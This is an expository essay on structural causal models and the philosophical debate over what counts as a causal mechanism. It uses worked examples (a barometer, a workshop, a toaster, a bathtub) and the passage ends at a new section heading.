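# Causal mechanisms in causal models and their role in explaining outcomes

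## What does a causal model contain, and what can it be asked to explain?

A structural causal model uses variables and equations to describe how the quantities in a system affect one another. Each variable that the model explains has one equation, which gives its value from those of its direct causes. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use such models to work out what a policy or treatment would do, and philosophers use them to clarify what causes and explanations are. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the earliest versions in the 1920s, the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo brought them into economics in 1943, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them much of their present form from the 1990s on.

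People who work with these models often call the equations mechanisms. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) treats each equation as representing a distinct mechanism in the world, which an outside action could modify without altering the others. Many philosophers and statisticians go further and hold that a causal explanation is incomplete without a mechanism. This view contains several claims, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what a model contains.

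### The parts of a model

When air pressure falls far enough, the reading on a barometer drops and a storm soon follows. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used this example in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. The barometer drop and the storm have become a standard example of two events that occur together although neither causes the other.

A variable is anything that can take more than one value. Three will do here, each with two values to keep the arithmetic short. *Pressure* is 1 on a day when the air pressure is low and 0 otherwise. *Reading* is 1 when the barometer shows low pressure, and *Storm* is 1 when a storm comes. The model has two equations:

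Reading := f(Pressure, u_R)

Storm := g(Pressure, u_S)

The term u_R stands for everything else that affects the reading, such as a sticking needle, and u_S stands for everything else that affects the storm, such as the moisture of the air. The general form is x := f(direct causes, u).

The sign := means "takes the value" and works in one direction only. An ordinary equation could be rearranged to solve for the pressure from the reading. A structural equation is an assignment that gives the value the reading would take if the pressure were set to a particular value. It implies nothing about what would happen to the pressure if somebody set the reading.

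Reading and Storm are *endogenous* variables, which means the model's equations determine their values. Pressure, u_R and u_S are *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model. The modeller chooses where to draw this division. A meteorologist who wanted to explain the pressure would add an equation for it, which would make Pressure endogenous. A model also depends on conditions that it doesn't include as variables. For example, the equation for Reading holds only if the barometer stays at one altitude, so carrying it up a mountain would require a different equation.

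A *context* is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If the pressure is low, the needle moves freely and the air is moist enough, the equations have only one result, a low reading and a storm. A context fixes every other value as long as the model has no loops. With loops, it may not. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2016) show this in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* with two variables that each copy the other. Any number solves those two equations. If one variable instead equals the other plus one, there is no solution. Feedback is common in nature, so excluding loops is a real restriction, but the barometer model has no loops.

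The last component is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which lets a model of one day describe many days. Bongers and colleagues' formal definition includes the same components: endogenous and exogenous variables, the values each can take, a function that specifies the causal mechanisms, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

A *causal graph* of the model has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. Here, arrows run from Pressure to Reading and from Pressure to Storm, but none connects Reading and Storm. The graph contains less information than the equations, since the same arrows would fit a world in which low pressure prevented storms. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. If we add a variable for the force on the barometer's spring, which comes between the pressure and the needle, pressure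 becomes an indirect cause of the reading.

### Observing the reading and setting it

Suppose the pressure is low on 20% of days. The reading matches the pressure except on 10% of days, when the instrument errs and shows the opposite. A storm occurs when the pressure is low and not otherwise, except on 10% of days, when other conditions reverse the usual result. The two kinds of exception are independent of each other and of the pressure. These probabilities come from an example with the same graph in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), where a potassium deficiency causes a woman both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines.

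A low reading then occurs on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of days. A low reading together with a storm occurs on 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17 of days. So when the barometer reads low, a storm follows with probability 0.17/0.26, or about 0.65. When it reads high, the same calculation gives about 0.12. The barometer is therefore useful for deciding whether to take a boat out.

The correlation disappears once we know the pressure. Storms come on nine in ten low-pressure days and one in ten high-pressure days, whatever the barometer reads. Hans Reichenbach, who developed a probabilistic theory of causation in the 1950s, described this as the common cause *screening off* one effect from the other.

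Pushing the needle to "low" by hand is an *intervention*, a change that sets a variable from outside and affects other variables only through it. Pearl writes this as do(Reading = 1). In the model, we replace the equation for Reading with Reading = 1 and leave the equation for Storm as it was. This relies on an assumption called modularity, that one equation can change while the others stay the same. Since Reading does not appear in the equation for Storm, the probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as if nobody had touched the needle.

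| What happens to the barometer | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|
| Someone observes a low reading | 0.65 |
| Someone observes a high reading | 0.12 |
| Someone sets the reading to low | 0.26 |
| Someone sets the reading to high | 0.26 |

By contrast, intervening to lower the pressure, do(Pressure = 1), would raise the probability of a low reading and the probability of a storm from 0.26 to 0.9 each.

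How an experimenter decides where to set a barometer's needle matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who sets the needle freely but checks the air pressure first and sets it to match. Readings and storms would still occur together, and the experimenter might conclude that barometers cause storms. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore attach conditions to an intervention. The experimenter's hand alone must determine the reading, it must not affect the storm except through the reading, nothing that influences storms independently of the reading may also influence the hand, and the hand must leave the storm's other causes unchanged. Setting the needle by coin toss would normally meet these conditions.

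The experiment provides information that the weather records lack. The same records would fit a rival model in which the reading sets the pressure and the pressure sets the storm, because that model also makes the reading and the storm independent once the pressure is known. For variables with a handful of values, records alone cannot distinguish the two models unless one also knows something about timing or the form of the equations. But the models predict different results when someone intervenes. In the rival model, pushing the needle to "low" would raise the probability of a storm to 0.65.

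### What would have happened

A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that last Tuesday the barometer read low and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the reading had been high?

The calculation has three steps. The first is to revise the probabilities of the contexts in light of what happened on Tuesday. Only two contexts fit. Either the pressure was low and both equations ran as usual (prior probability 0.162), or the pressure was high and both exceptions occurred (prior probability 0.008). Low pressure on Tuesday is therefore about 95 per cent probable. The second step is to replace the equation for Reading with Reading = 0. The third is to solve the altered equations in the two remaining contexts. The storm comes in both, so it would certainly have come.

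The answer changes if the question is whether the storm would have come had the pressure been high. There would have been no storm in the first context but still one in the second, so there is a 95 per cent chance that Tuesday would have been calm. For an arbitrary day, the intervention do(Pressure = 0) gives a 90 per cent chance of calm. The two figures differ because the counterfactual calculation uses Tuesday's events as evidence about Tuesday's other conditions.

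The gap between an intervention's average effect and its effect in a single case can be much wider. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. You guess heads and lose. Guessing heads is no better as a policy than guessing tails, so the average effect of the intervention is zero. But on this toss, guessing tails would have won you the money.

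In everyday reasoning, a forecaster might say that if the reading had been high, the pressure would probably have been high too, and so there would have been no storm. This is a reasonable inference from a reading to its likely cause, but it isn't how one evaluates a counterfactual in a structural model. There, an intervention always makes the change, and the consequences of that change run only from causes to effects.

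### Three things one may want explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum*. With the same model in hand, one may be after quite different ones.

Explaining a single outcome, such as Tuesday's storm, means naming an *actual cause*, an event that caused that particular outcome (the exact definition of this relation has long been disputed). A true generalisation is not enough to identify one. Low pressure causes storms, but in the model 8 days in every hundred have both high pressure and a storm, and these account for nearly a third of all storms. If Tuesday was such a day, low pressure did not cause its storm. Similarly, "Smoking causes lung cancer" is not about any particular person, whereas "Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer" implies that Jill smoked, that she got lung cancer and that her smoking caused it.

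One may instead want to explain a general dependence, such as why storms tend to follow low readings. Reichenbach's answer was that the common cause explains the correlation, and the two equations show how, since Pressure appears in both. Why storms depend on pressure is a further question, because the model has an equation for that dependence but nothing from which to derive it. Physics can often supply the derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a long, straight, charged wire, whose electric field is inversely proportional to the distance from it. That formula follows from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the distribution of charge along it. The same law can be used to derive what the field would be if the wire were bent into a loop.

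One may also want to explain a change in how often an outcome occurs. Suppose that storms in the region go from 26 days in a hundred to 34. Perhaps low pressure has become more common, rising from 20 days in a hundred to 30, so that 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Or perhaps low pressure is as common as before, but storms under high pressure have become twice as likely, so that 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Barometer readings can distinguish the two explanations, because low readings also rise to 34 days in a hundred if low pressure has become more common, but stay at 26 if only the chance of storms under high pressure has changed.

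Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, made this sort of question precise by asking which mechanisms are responsible for the change. They define "mechanism" a little more widely than Halpern and Pearl do. A variable's mechanism is the probabilities of its values given its direct causes, or just the probabilities of its values if it has no causes in the model. More frequent low pressure therefore counts as a changed mechanism. Their method can compare groups as well as dates, and their main example is the difference between men's and women's incomes. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, take up a version of the question that managers of an online marketplace face every month, namely whether a fall in revenue came from traffic, prices or the selection of goods.

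### The claim about mechanisms

The claim is that explaining any of these things requires a mechanism. "Mechanism" may here mean what a structural equation represents, which is how one variable responds to its direct causes. It may also mean what biologists usually mean by it, a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. A randomised trial can support the conclusion that a drug causes recovery, and so support an equation in which recovery depends on the drug, while the drug's "mechanism of action" in the body remains unknown.

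On either meaning, the claim takes four separate forms:

- A mechanism is needed to state an explanation. Someone who accounts for Tuesday's storm by saying that the pressure was low has left out part of the explanation, namely how storms depend on pressure.
- A mechanism is needed to explain a single case. That low pressure raises the chance of a storm from 0.1 to 0.9 is a fact about many days, and it takes knowledge of how outcomes come about to say what produced the storm on this one.
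- A mechanism is needed to establish a cause. However many records or experiments link low pressure to storms, nobody may conclude that the one causes the other without knowing how it could.
- A mechanism is needed to explain by a cause already established. Even after experiments have settled that a drug cures, "she took the drug" does not explain a patient's recovery until someone knows how the drug works.

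A person can accept some of these and reject others. A doctor might accept from a good trial that a drug works, without knowing how it acts in the body, and still say that nobody has explained why the patients got better.

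## What is a mechanism in a structural causal model, and can it change on its own?

Whether explanations need mechanisms depends on what counts as a mechanism. In a structural causal model, a mechanism is only the way one variable responds to its direct causes. A one-way equation, from causes to effect, can represent that response without describing the physical process behind it, even for values of the causes that have never occurred. Such a mechanism differs from a formula that merely fits the data because it is modular, meaning that one equation can be changed while the others stay the same. Philosophers have disputed for decades how many real systems are modular.

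### A formula that fits but is not a mechanism

Imagine a workshop in which machines stamp out metal brackets and workers screw each bracket to a board. Let X be the number of machines running, M the number of brackets made per minute and Y the number of screws used per minute. Each machine makes two brackets a minute, and each bracket takes three screws:

M := 2X + U₁

Y := 3M + U₂

U₁ is the number of brackets people make by hand, and U₂ is the number of screws they drop or lose. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 6X + 3U₁ + U₂, so the combined coefficient from X to Y is 6. With ten machines, no handmade brackets and no lost screws, the workshop makes 20 brackets and uses 60 screws a minute.

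The combined equation fits the records as well as the original pair does. It also correctly predicts that switching on an eleventh machine will use six more screws a minute. Now suppose the tools wear down until each machine makes only one bracket a minute. The first equation becomes M := X + U₁, while the second stays the same because a bracket still takes three screws. The coefficient in the combined equation falls from 6 to 3, and ten machines now use 30 screws a minute. The old combined equation no longer holds, even though the workers handle screws just as they did before.

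The combined formula merges two mechanisms and changes whenever either of them does, so it is not itself a mechanism of this system. If the coefficient halved, someone who had recorded only machines and screws could not tell whether the machines had slowed down or a new design used half as many screws per bracket.

Any number of other formulas fit the old records from when the machines were new. For example, replacing one of the three Ms in the second equation with 2X + U₁ gives Y = 2M + 2X + U₁ + U₂. As a structural equation, this would falsely imply that an extra machine uses two more screws even if somebody keeps the number of brackets fixed. Only the original pair of equations gives correct answers when one part of the workshop changes.

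Whether a formula counts as a mechanism depends on the choice of variables. A model without M would need the combined formula as its equation for Y, and that formula would work as long as the machines' speed stayed the same. Likewise, "three screws per bracket" may combine several steps in a worker's routine, each of which could change.

### From autonomy to the do-operator

Econometricians ran into this problem between the world wars. *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*, by Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, recounts how Frisch, a leading Norwegian econometrician, devised a method for analysing systems of structural equations. He called the property that the combined formula lacks *autonomy*. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant explains Frisch's concept as a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays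 the same when other things change. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used the word in a related sense, for a relation that can be moved from one model to another. The screw equation is autonomous in both senses. It still holds when the tools wear, and a workshop with different machines could use it unaltered but could not reuse the coefficient of 6.

Trygve Haavelmo, Frisch's student and assistant, went to the United States in 1939 to study how economists could test their laws against data, which led to *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). His important work on interventions is a paper from 1943. Kawalec quotes Pearl as saying that Haavelmo was the first to recognise that economic models could guide policy. Pearl's *Hunting Causes with Cartwright* (2007) describes how Haavelmo represented holding a variable constant by adding a term to the right-hand side of its equation. If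 the manager wants exactly 15 brackets a minute, the added term is 15 − 2X − U₁, which cancels everything else and leaves M = 15. The screw equation then gives 45 screws plus any that people lose. Pearl's do-operator reaches the same result by deleting the old right-hand side and writing M := 15.

In 1953, Herbert Simon asked how to recover the direction of causation from equations written with ordinary equals signs. His method, *causal ordering*, starts from the exogenous variables and finds the smallest group of equations that can be solved on its own. It solves that group, substitutes the results into the remaining equations and repeats. In the workshop example, M is the only unknown in M = 2X + U₁, so M comes first. Once M is known, Y is the only unknown in Y = 3M + U₂, so Y comes after M. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) reports that Simon's original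 version required solving problems with no known fast general method, but that a later version from 1995 is efficient.

Simon's procedure derives a causal order from a list of equations, but someone must already know which equations describe mechanisms. If we replace the screw equation with the combined formula, the procedure makes X a direct cause of both M and Y and omits the arrow from M to Y.

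Modern statisticians use "autonomy", "invariance" and "modularity" for much the same assumption. Wang and colleagues treat it as the link between the world researchers observe and the one an intervention would create. They illustrate it with a job-training programme in which education and motivation affect both who enrols and who later finds work. If officials assign the places, they replace the equation for enrolment, but under the assumption the equation for employment stays the same. The assumption would be false if, for example, people ordered to attend learned less than equally motivated volunteers.

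### Is the mechanism the function, the noise or the distribution?

Writers on causal models disagree about which part of Storm := g(Pressure, u_S) to call the mechanism. The narrowest choice is the function g. Lange and Kording (2025) use the word this way in their review of structural causal models in *Causality in the human niche*. The function specifies that a storm comes when the pressure is low, unless an exception reverses the result, but it doesn't specify how often exceptions occur. If a barometer's needle used to stick on 10% of days and now sticks on 20%, the function for the reading stays the same, although most people would say that something in the instrument had changed.

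Adding the noise term and its probabilities to the function fixes this, because together they give both the overall frequencies and the counterfactuals for a particular day. The drawback is that one has to know a lot. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, points out that nobody can check an estimate of a counterfactual outcome directly, because the alternative never took place.

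A third option is to drop the function and the noise and keep only the conditional distribution, which gives the probabilities of the effect's values given its direct causes. Budhathoki and colleagues do this, as do Rabel and Runge (2026) in *Symmetries and Causality*. One advantage is that an intervention is then the same kind of object as a mechanism, a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes.

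For the storm, the conditional distribution consists of two probabilities, 0.9 under low pressure and 0.1 under high pressure. More than one function fits them. The usual effect of pressure might reverse on one day in ten, as in the barometer model. Alternatively, pressure might have its usual effect on eight days in ten, while on one day there is a storm whatever the pressure and on one there is none. Both functions give 0.9 and 0.1, and both give the same results for any intervention on the pressure. But low pressure prevents a storm on some days in the barometer model and never does in the alternative, a difference that the conditional distribution doesn't capture.

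A conditional distribution estimated from records can also misrepresent the mechanism. Suppose that apprentices make brackets by hand and lose many screws. On days when they are in, U₁ and U₂ both rise, so extra brackets tend to coincide with extra lost screws. A line fitted to the records of brackets and screws will have a slope above 3, although each bracket still takes three screws. The observed distribution matches the response to an intervention only if the noise terms are independent or the analyst has measured whatever connects them. Lange and Kording call that independence "a modeling approximation or a convenient fiction".

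The choice between deterministic functions and conditional distributions matters less than it may seem to, because one can make a distribution more detailed. Lange and Kording argue, against many writers, that a model can support counterfactuals without deterministic functions. They say it needs some unobserved variable whose value one can infer from what happened and carry over to the alternative case, and a model built from conditional distributions may contain such variables. The conditional distribution is enough to tell how often storms would come under some policy. To tell whether Tuesday's storm would still have come under that policy, one needs the function with its noise, or hidden variables that serve the same purpose.

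### The principle of independent mechanisms

The machine-learning researchers Dominik Janzing, Bernhard Schölkopf and Jonas Peters have defended a stronger principle about how mechanisms relate. When the noise terms are independent and there are no loops, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

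The principle is that these factors are independent of one another. Following Janzing and Schölkopf, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states it as the condition that a change in one mechanism "does not inform or influence any other mechanism".

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf's textbook explains the idea with the altitudes and average temperatures of towns. Higher towns are colder. If we could raise a town, it would cool, but heating it would not lower its altitude. So altitude is the cause, and the physics of the atmosphere is the mechanism that connects it with temperature.

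Comparing two hypothetical countries shows what independence adds. In the first, half the towns are high, and a town is cold with probability 0.8 if it is high and 0.2 if it is low. Half of all towns are then cold, and 80% of the cold ones are high. The second country is flatter, and only a fifth of its towns are high. The atmosphere works the same way in both countries, so the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same, but now 32% of towns are cold, and only half of the cold ones are high. The countries differ only in the share of high towns when described from cause to effect, but a description from effect to cause has to change both the share of cold towns and the probability that a cold town is high.

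The word "influence" in the principle expresses ordinary modularity, while "inform" adds a second claim. Lange and Kording recommend treating these as two principles. The interventional principle is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Under the statistical principle, knowing one mechanism gives you no information about another, as if each had been drawn separately from a pool. Janzing and Schölkopf made the statistical version exact with *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The shortest description of the whole distribution should be about as long as the shortest descriptions of its factors added together. If it were much shorter, the factors would share information.

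A system can be modular and still break the statistical principle. Let O be the outdoor temperature and I the indoor temperature, each measured as a difference from some normal value, and let H be the heating. An engineer knows that each unit of heating raises the indoor temperature by half a degree, and so designs a controller that supplies two units for every degree of cold:

H := −2O

I := O + 0.5H

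The two paths from O to I cancel, so the indoor temperature stays constant. Beretta gives equations of this form, with added noise, to show how a real causal influence can disappear from the data. The equations are modular, since someone can fix the heater at one level and the indoor temperature will then follow the outdoor temperature degree for degree. But they are not independent in the statistical sense. The engineer chose −2 because of the 0.5, so anyone who knows the controller's purpose can work out either number from the other.

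The definition of a structural causal model does not rule out such a controller, so the statistical principle is an addition to it. Wang and colleagues derive a principle of independent mechanisms from autonomy and independent noise, but they derive only the interventional part, that each mechanism stays the same when the distributions of other variables change. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, likewise lists modular interventions and the separability of mechanisms as two principles.

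Accepting the statistical principle can help researchers decide which of two correlated variables is the cause, even when no experiment is possible. They look for the direction in which the factors appear unrelated. Whether the principle holds is an empirical matter. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) presents it as a premise about many natural environments, in which mechanisms are only approximately separate. For example, a change in the lighting does not alter the shapes of the objects in a room. Lange and Kording give an everyday counterexample. A person looking for the lights in an unfamiliar room finds a push button where a toggle switch would usually be, and correctly guesses what it does from knowing how toggle switches work. Similar objects tend to have similar mechanisms, and people learn quickly because knowing about one does tell them about another.

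### Cartwright's toaster

In *Modularity* (2001), Nancy Cartwright argues that even plain modularity generally fails. She says it might mean either that a different system is possible, with the same laws except the one governing a chosen effect, or that each effect in the existing system has its own private cause, which can set it to any value in its range whatever the other causes are doing. In the workshop, U₁ and U₂ are supposed to be such private causes. Cartwright finds no grounds for assuming that the alternative systems are always possible, but her paper is mainly about private causes.

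Cartwright's main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. The circuit powers an electromagnet, which pulls back a catch and releases a lever. The lever moves the toast rack and also breaks the circuit. Cartwright asks what cause could affect only the rack. Bolts fix the rack to the lever, so as long as the toaster is intact, the rack goes wherever the lever takes it. Yet the lever's movement clearly causes the rack's movement.

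Cartwright thinks that counting the bolts as the rack's private cause confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster of that design. She also doubts that the bolts could serve as a noise term, which needs a probability distribution and must be independent of the other noise terms. Among toasters that match the design, the bolts are always in place, so they don't vary. Among all the toasters a factory makes, some will have loose bolts, but a bad day at the factory may loosen several parts at once, in which case the noise terms would not be independent.

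Cartwright also argues that if causation required modularity, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse, because each step towards the explosion would have to be open to separate interference. Nor could anyone seal a device in a vacuum so that breaking the seal disturbed every part of it. If someone did build either device, we would have to conclude that its steps did not cause one another, even if they passed every other test for causation. She finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C itself comes about.

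Defenders of modularity often reply that experiments depend on it, since the experimenter must change the cause without affecting the outcome by some other route. Cartwright answers with the placebo effect. Giving patients a drug also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers account for this by giving a control group a dummy pill that also makes them feel cared for, rather than by looking for a way to deliver the drug without that effect. If treated patients improve by 7 points and those on the dummy pill by 2, and the two effects add up, the drug itself contributes 5. The experimenter has to know the size of the effect by other routes, but it doesn't have to be zero.

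### Hausman and Woodward's defence

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward connect causation with what people could do. Cartwright quotes Hausman's reason for wanting a notion of causation in addition to laws: "Because human beings are actors, not just spectators." Someone who only wants to predict a storm can read a barometer, but someone who wants to prevent one needs to know whether moving the needle would help. That question assumes that the needle could move without its usual cause.

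Cartwright also reports Hausman's answer to cases like the toaster. Hausman argues that the cause we mention is rarely the complete cause, which includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances. Two effects of the same lever are unlikely to share all of these. For example, something could jam the rack without affecting the circuit. Cartwright replies that such a disturbance usually destroys the connection between lever and rack, whereas a private cause would have to leave that connection working and add its own contribution.

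In a 1999 essay, Hausman and Woodward used modularity to argue for the *causal Markov condition*, the condition that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable carries no further information about anything except its own effects. The barometer model meets this condition, since the reading gives no further information about storms once we know the pressure. Applied to this case, their argument is roughly this. With the pressure held fixed, the reading may still vary because the needle sticks, and this leftover variation affects the reading much as an experimenter moving the needle would. If storms still varied with the reading, then moving the needle would change the weather, and the reading would be a cause of storms. Since it isn't a cause, the reading and storms must be uncorrelated when the pressure is fixed. The argument matters a great deal because many methods for inferring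 causes from correlations assume the Markov condition.

In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, Cartwright (2002) rejected all three. Her best-known counterexample to the causal Markov condition is a chemical process that yields the desired chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant if and only if it yields the chemical. If we know only that the process ran, the probability of pollution is 0.8, but it rises to 1 if we also know that the chemical formed. The common cause therefore fails to screen off one effect from the other, as the condition requires it to. An obvious repair is to add a variable for whether the reaction took place, which would screen off the two effects. The dispute is over whether such an intermediate step must always exist, or whether a cause can produce two effects together by a single chance event.

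In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward conceded that Cartwright had exposed "some gaps and difficulties" in their argument. They reconstructed the argument and questioned whether the Markov condition typically fails for by-products of chance processes.

Cartwright's toaster example refutes the claim that every working causal system contains a separate way to change each effect. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an alternative system is possible. We can unbolt the rack so that the lever moves while the rack stays still. Cartwright would say that this is no longer the same toaster. But the equation for the rack is meant to describe how the rack depends on the lever, and removing the bolts is a sensible way to learn about that dependence.

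### Pearl's reply

Cartwright gave another example, a carburettor, in a 2007 book. The geometry of the carburettor's chamber appears in several of the equations that describe how petrol and air flow through it. An engineer can't change one of these equations without redesigning the chamber, which changes the others too. Cartwright considers this typical of good design, since giving every causal connection its own physical part would waste space and materials.

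Pearl answers, in a post about the book, that replacing an equation is a symbolic operation and "makes no claims about the physical means available to ...". One can always write down a model with one equation changed and calculate what follows, even if nobody could make that change in practice.

Pearl also denies that shared parameters prevent separate interventions. Two objects in free fall have accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g. We can't change gravity for only one of them, but we can catch the first object, which replaces its equation with a₁ = 0 and leaves a₂ = g alone. The hand's force cancels gravity, just as Haavelmo's added term cancels the rest of an equation. Similarly, Pearl suggests that a flow regulator could fix one flow in the carburettor without changing the shape of the chamber. In economics, he adds, one can often change what people know. To test whether employers discriminate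 by sex, a researcher need only change what the employer believes an applicant's sex to be.

This is a good answer to the carburettor example, because overriding a mechanism is easier than redesigning it. But it doesn't help with the toaster, because the bolts transmit force both ways. Holding the rack still would also hold the lever still, so there is no way to override the rack's equation while the rest of the toaster runs as usual.

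Pearl relies on the symbolic operation for such cases. In his example, governments may be unable to stop people from smoking, though they can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and sometimes calculate it from experiments that they can carry out. In the workshop, suppose that nobody can set the number of brackets directly, but switching on one more machine adds two brackets and six screws. The manager can divide 6 by 2 to get 3, the coefficient of the screw equation, and so learn that setting the number of brackets one higher would add three screws.

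That calculation assumes that machines use screws only in the brackets they make. If each machine also needed one screw a minute for its own repair, an extra machine would use seven screws a minute, and the manager would wrongly conclude that a bracket takes 3.5. Pearl is right that defining an effect requires no physical separability, but the answer is true of the workshop only if the other mechanisms behave as the altered model assumes. Beretta distinguishes the rule of leaving the other equations unchanged, which just translates an intervention into symbols, from the assumption that the system's other mechanisms stay unchanged, which may be false.

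Cartwright doubts that planners can predict a policy's effects from an ideal intervention, because real policies rarely change exactly one thing. Pearl replies that one can often represent such a policy as several ideal interventions and calculate their joint effect. This works if the planner knows which mechanisms the policy will change, but Cartwright's point was that planners often don't know this.

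### Systems at equilibrium

A bathtub with the tap running and the drain open raises a different difficulty. Mooij analyses it in detail, simplifying an example from Simon and Yumi Iwasaki. The water level rises until as much water leaves as enters, and then three equations hold:

Outflow = inflow

Outflow = drain area × √pressure

Pressure = gravity × depth

Let the inflow be 10, the drain area 1 and gravity 10, in units chosen to fit the equations. The outflow is then 10, the pressure 100 and the depth 10. Now suppose someone sets the depth to 2.5. Mooij describes three ways to do this, each of which replaces a different equation.

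| What happens to the bath | Equation replaced | Depth | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Someone cuts the sides down so that it overflows | Outflow = inflow | 2.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Someone disables the drain and reroutes the inflow to the outflow | The drain equation | 2.5 | 25 | 10 |
| Someone seals the bath at that height, completely full | Pressure = gravity × depth | 2.5 | 100 | 10 |

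The depth is the same in all three cases, but the other values differ, so do(Depth = 2.5) has no single meaning. This problem didn't arise in the barometer model because each variable it explained had its own equation to replace. In the bath at equilibrium, no equation belongs to depth in this way. Depth changes over time because inflow and outflow differ, but the equation that sets them equal doesn't include depth. Mooij proposes naming both the equation and the variable when describing an intervention. Even then, three of the nine possible pairings have no solution. For example, if someone fixes the outflow at 8 by replacing the drain equation while the tap still supplies 10, inflow and outflow can never balance.

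Mooij's result gives a concrete sense to Thomas's remark that deciding which physical manipulation do(X = x) represents is itself a conjecture. Lange and Kording find something similar in a ring of standing dominoes. Each domino can knock over either neighbour, so the direction of the arrows depends on which domino someone pushes and which way. In the bath, the outflow fixes the pressure, which fixes the depth, but cutting down the sides reverses this order, so that the depth fixes the pressure and the pressure fixes the outflow.

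Equilibrium equations also omit what happens before a system settles. Doubling the drain area at first doubles the outflow from 10 to 20. The water level then drops, the pressure falls, and the outflow returns to 10 with the depth at 2.5. A model of the settled bath would show no effect of the drain on the outflow, even though the outflow rose temporarily. Biologists and engineers call this complete return *perfect adaptation*. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) discusses it together with work by Naftali Weinberger, who showed in 2023 that a system may reach different equilibria, with different causal orders, depending on whether someone clamps a variable or lets it settle.

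*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) concludes that, in general, a model with loops describes the state a feedback system settles into, not how it gets there. Intervening on the equations for the settled state may therefore give a different answer from intervening on the process and waiting for it to settle. An intervention can also leave a process without any equilibrium, as *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) notes. For example, if a bath had sides of unlimited height and the tap kept running, plugging the drain would make the water rise forever.

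The three laws of the bath are still separate, and someone can replace any one of them while the other two hold, but pairing each law with one variable fails. For many other systems, the pairing works. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes a method, published in 2013, that starts from differential equations and uses their resting states to derive a structural causal model that keeps its meaning under intervention. Gene networks, hormones and markets are candidates for such models. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) surveys further work by Mooij and collaborators on when the settled states of a changing system match the solutions of a structural causal model. Beretta's thesis gives a general method for a class of step-by-step random processes, provided they are stable.

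### Systems that adapt

The bath's laws stay the same while its water level adjusts, but in living things and societies the laws themselves may change. Beretta gives the example of an equation in which a patient's immune response depends on the presence of a virus. The immune system learns from exposure, so its response to the same virus may be different a year later, even without an intervention. An intervention meant to change one mechanism can also change another. For example, a vaccination campaign removes the virus from many patients, but the virus may evolve until the vaccine no longer works.

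Wang and colleagues mention that a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, so that the equation for the outcome differs between people who take the treatment as usual and people whom a researcher assigns to it. Beretta also describes a competition that selects the ten best candidates. An equation that made each candidate's success depend only on that candidate's own score would predict that five extra points help, but if everybody gains five points, the same ten people win. The equation omits the other candidates' scores, which also affect who wins.

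We can often also account for adaptation by adding what the equation omitted. For the immune system, we can add a variable for memory, with one equation for how today's response depends on the virus and the memory, and another for how today's exposure alters tomorrow's memory. The patient's response then changes from year to year while both equations stay the same. The mechanism seemed to change only because the original equation left out memory as a cause. However, the new model is larger and requires us to know how memory forms, which may be harder to discover than how the response depends on the virus.

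This remedy stops working sooner for an evolving virus, because nobody can list in advance every variant that may appear. An alternative is to state the conditions under which an equation is supposed to hold. Rabel and Runge include this in their definition, which specifies for each mechanism the region where it applies and the changes that leave it unaltered. An equation for how well a vaccine protects could then apply to this winter's strains without being expected to hold for next winter's.

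## How does an equation relate to the parts and processes that produce an outcome?

An equation for how well a vaccine protects people might give the number of infections from the number of doses. This equation represents a *mechanism of a model*. A biologist who asks how the vaccine works wants to know the *mechanism of a phenomenon*, meaning the parts that together produce it, such as antibodies and cells, and what they do to the virus. Replacing the equation with several that follow this process step by step can bring the model closer to the biology. Philosophers disagree about whether those equations capture the whole mechanism or leave out the arrangement of parts that makes the steps possible.

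### What biologists' mechanisms are

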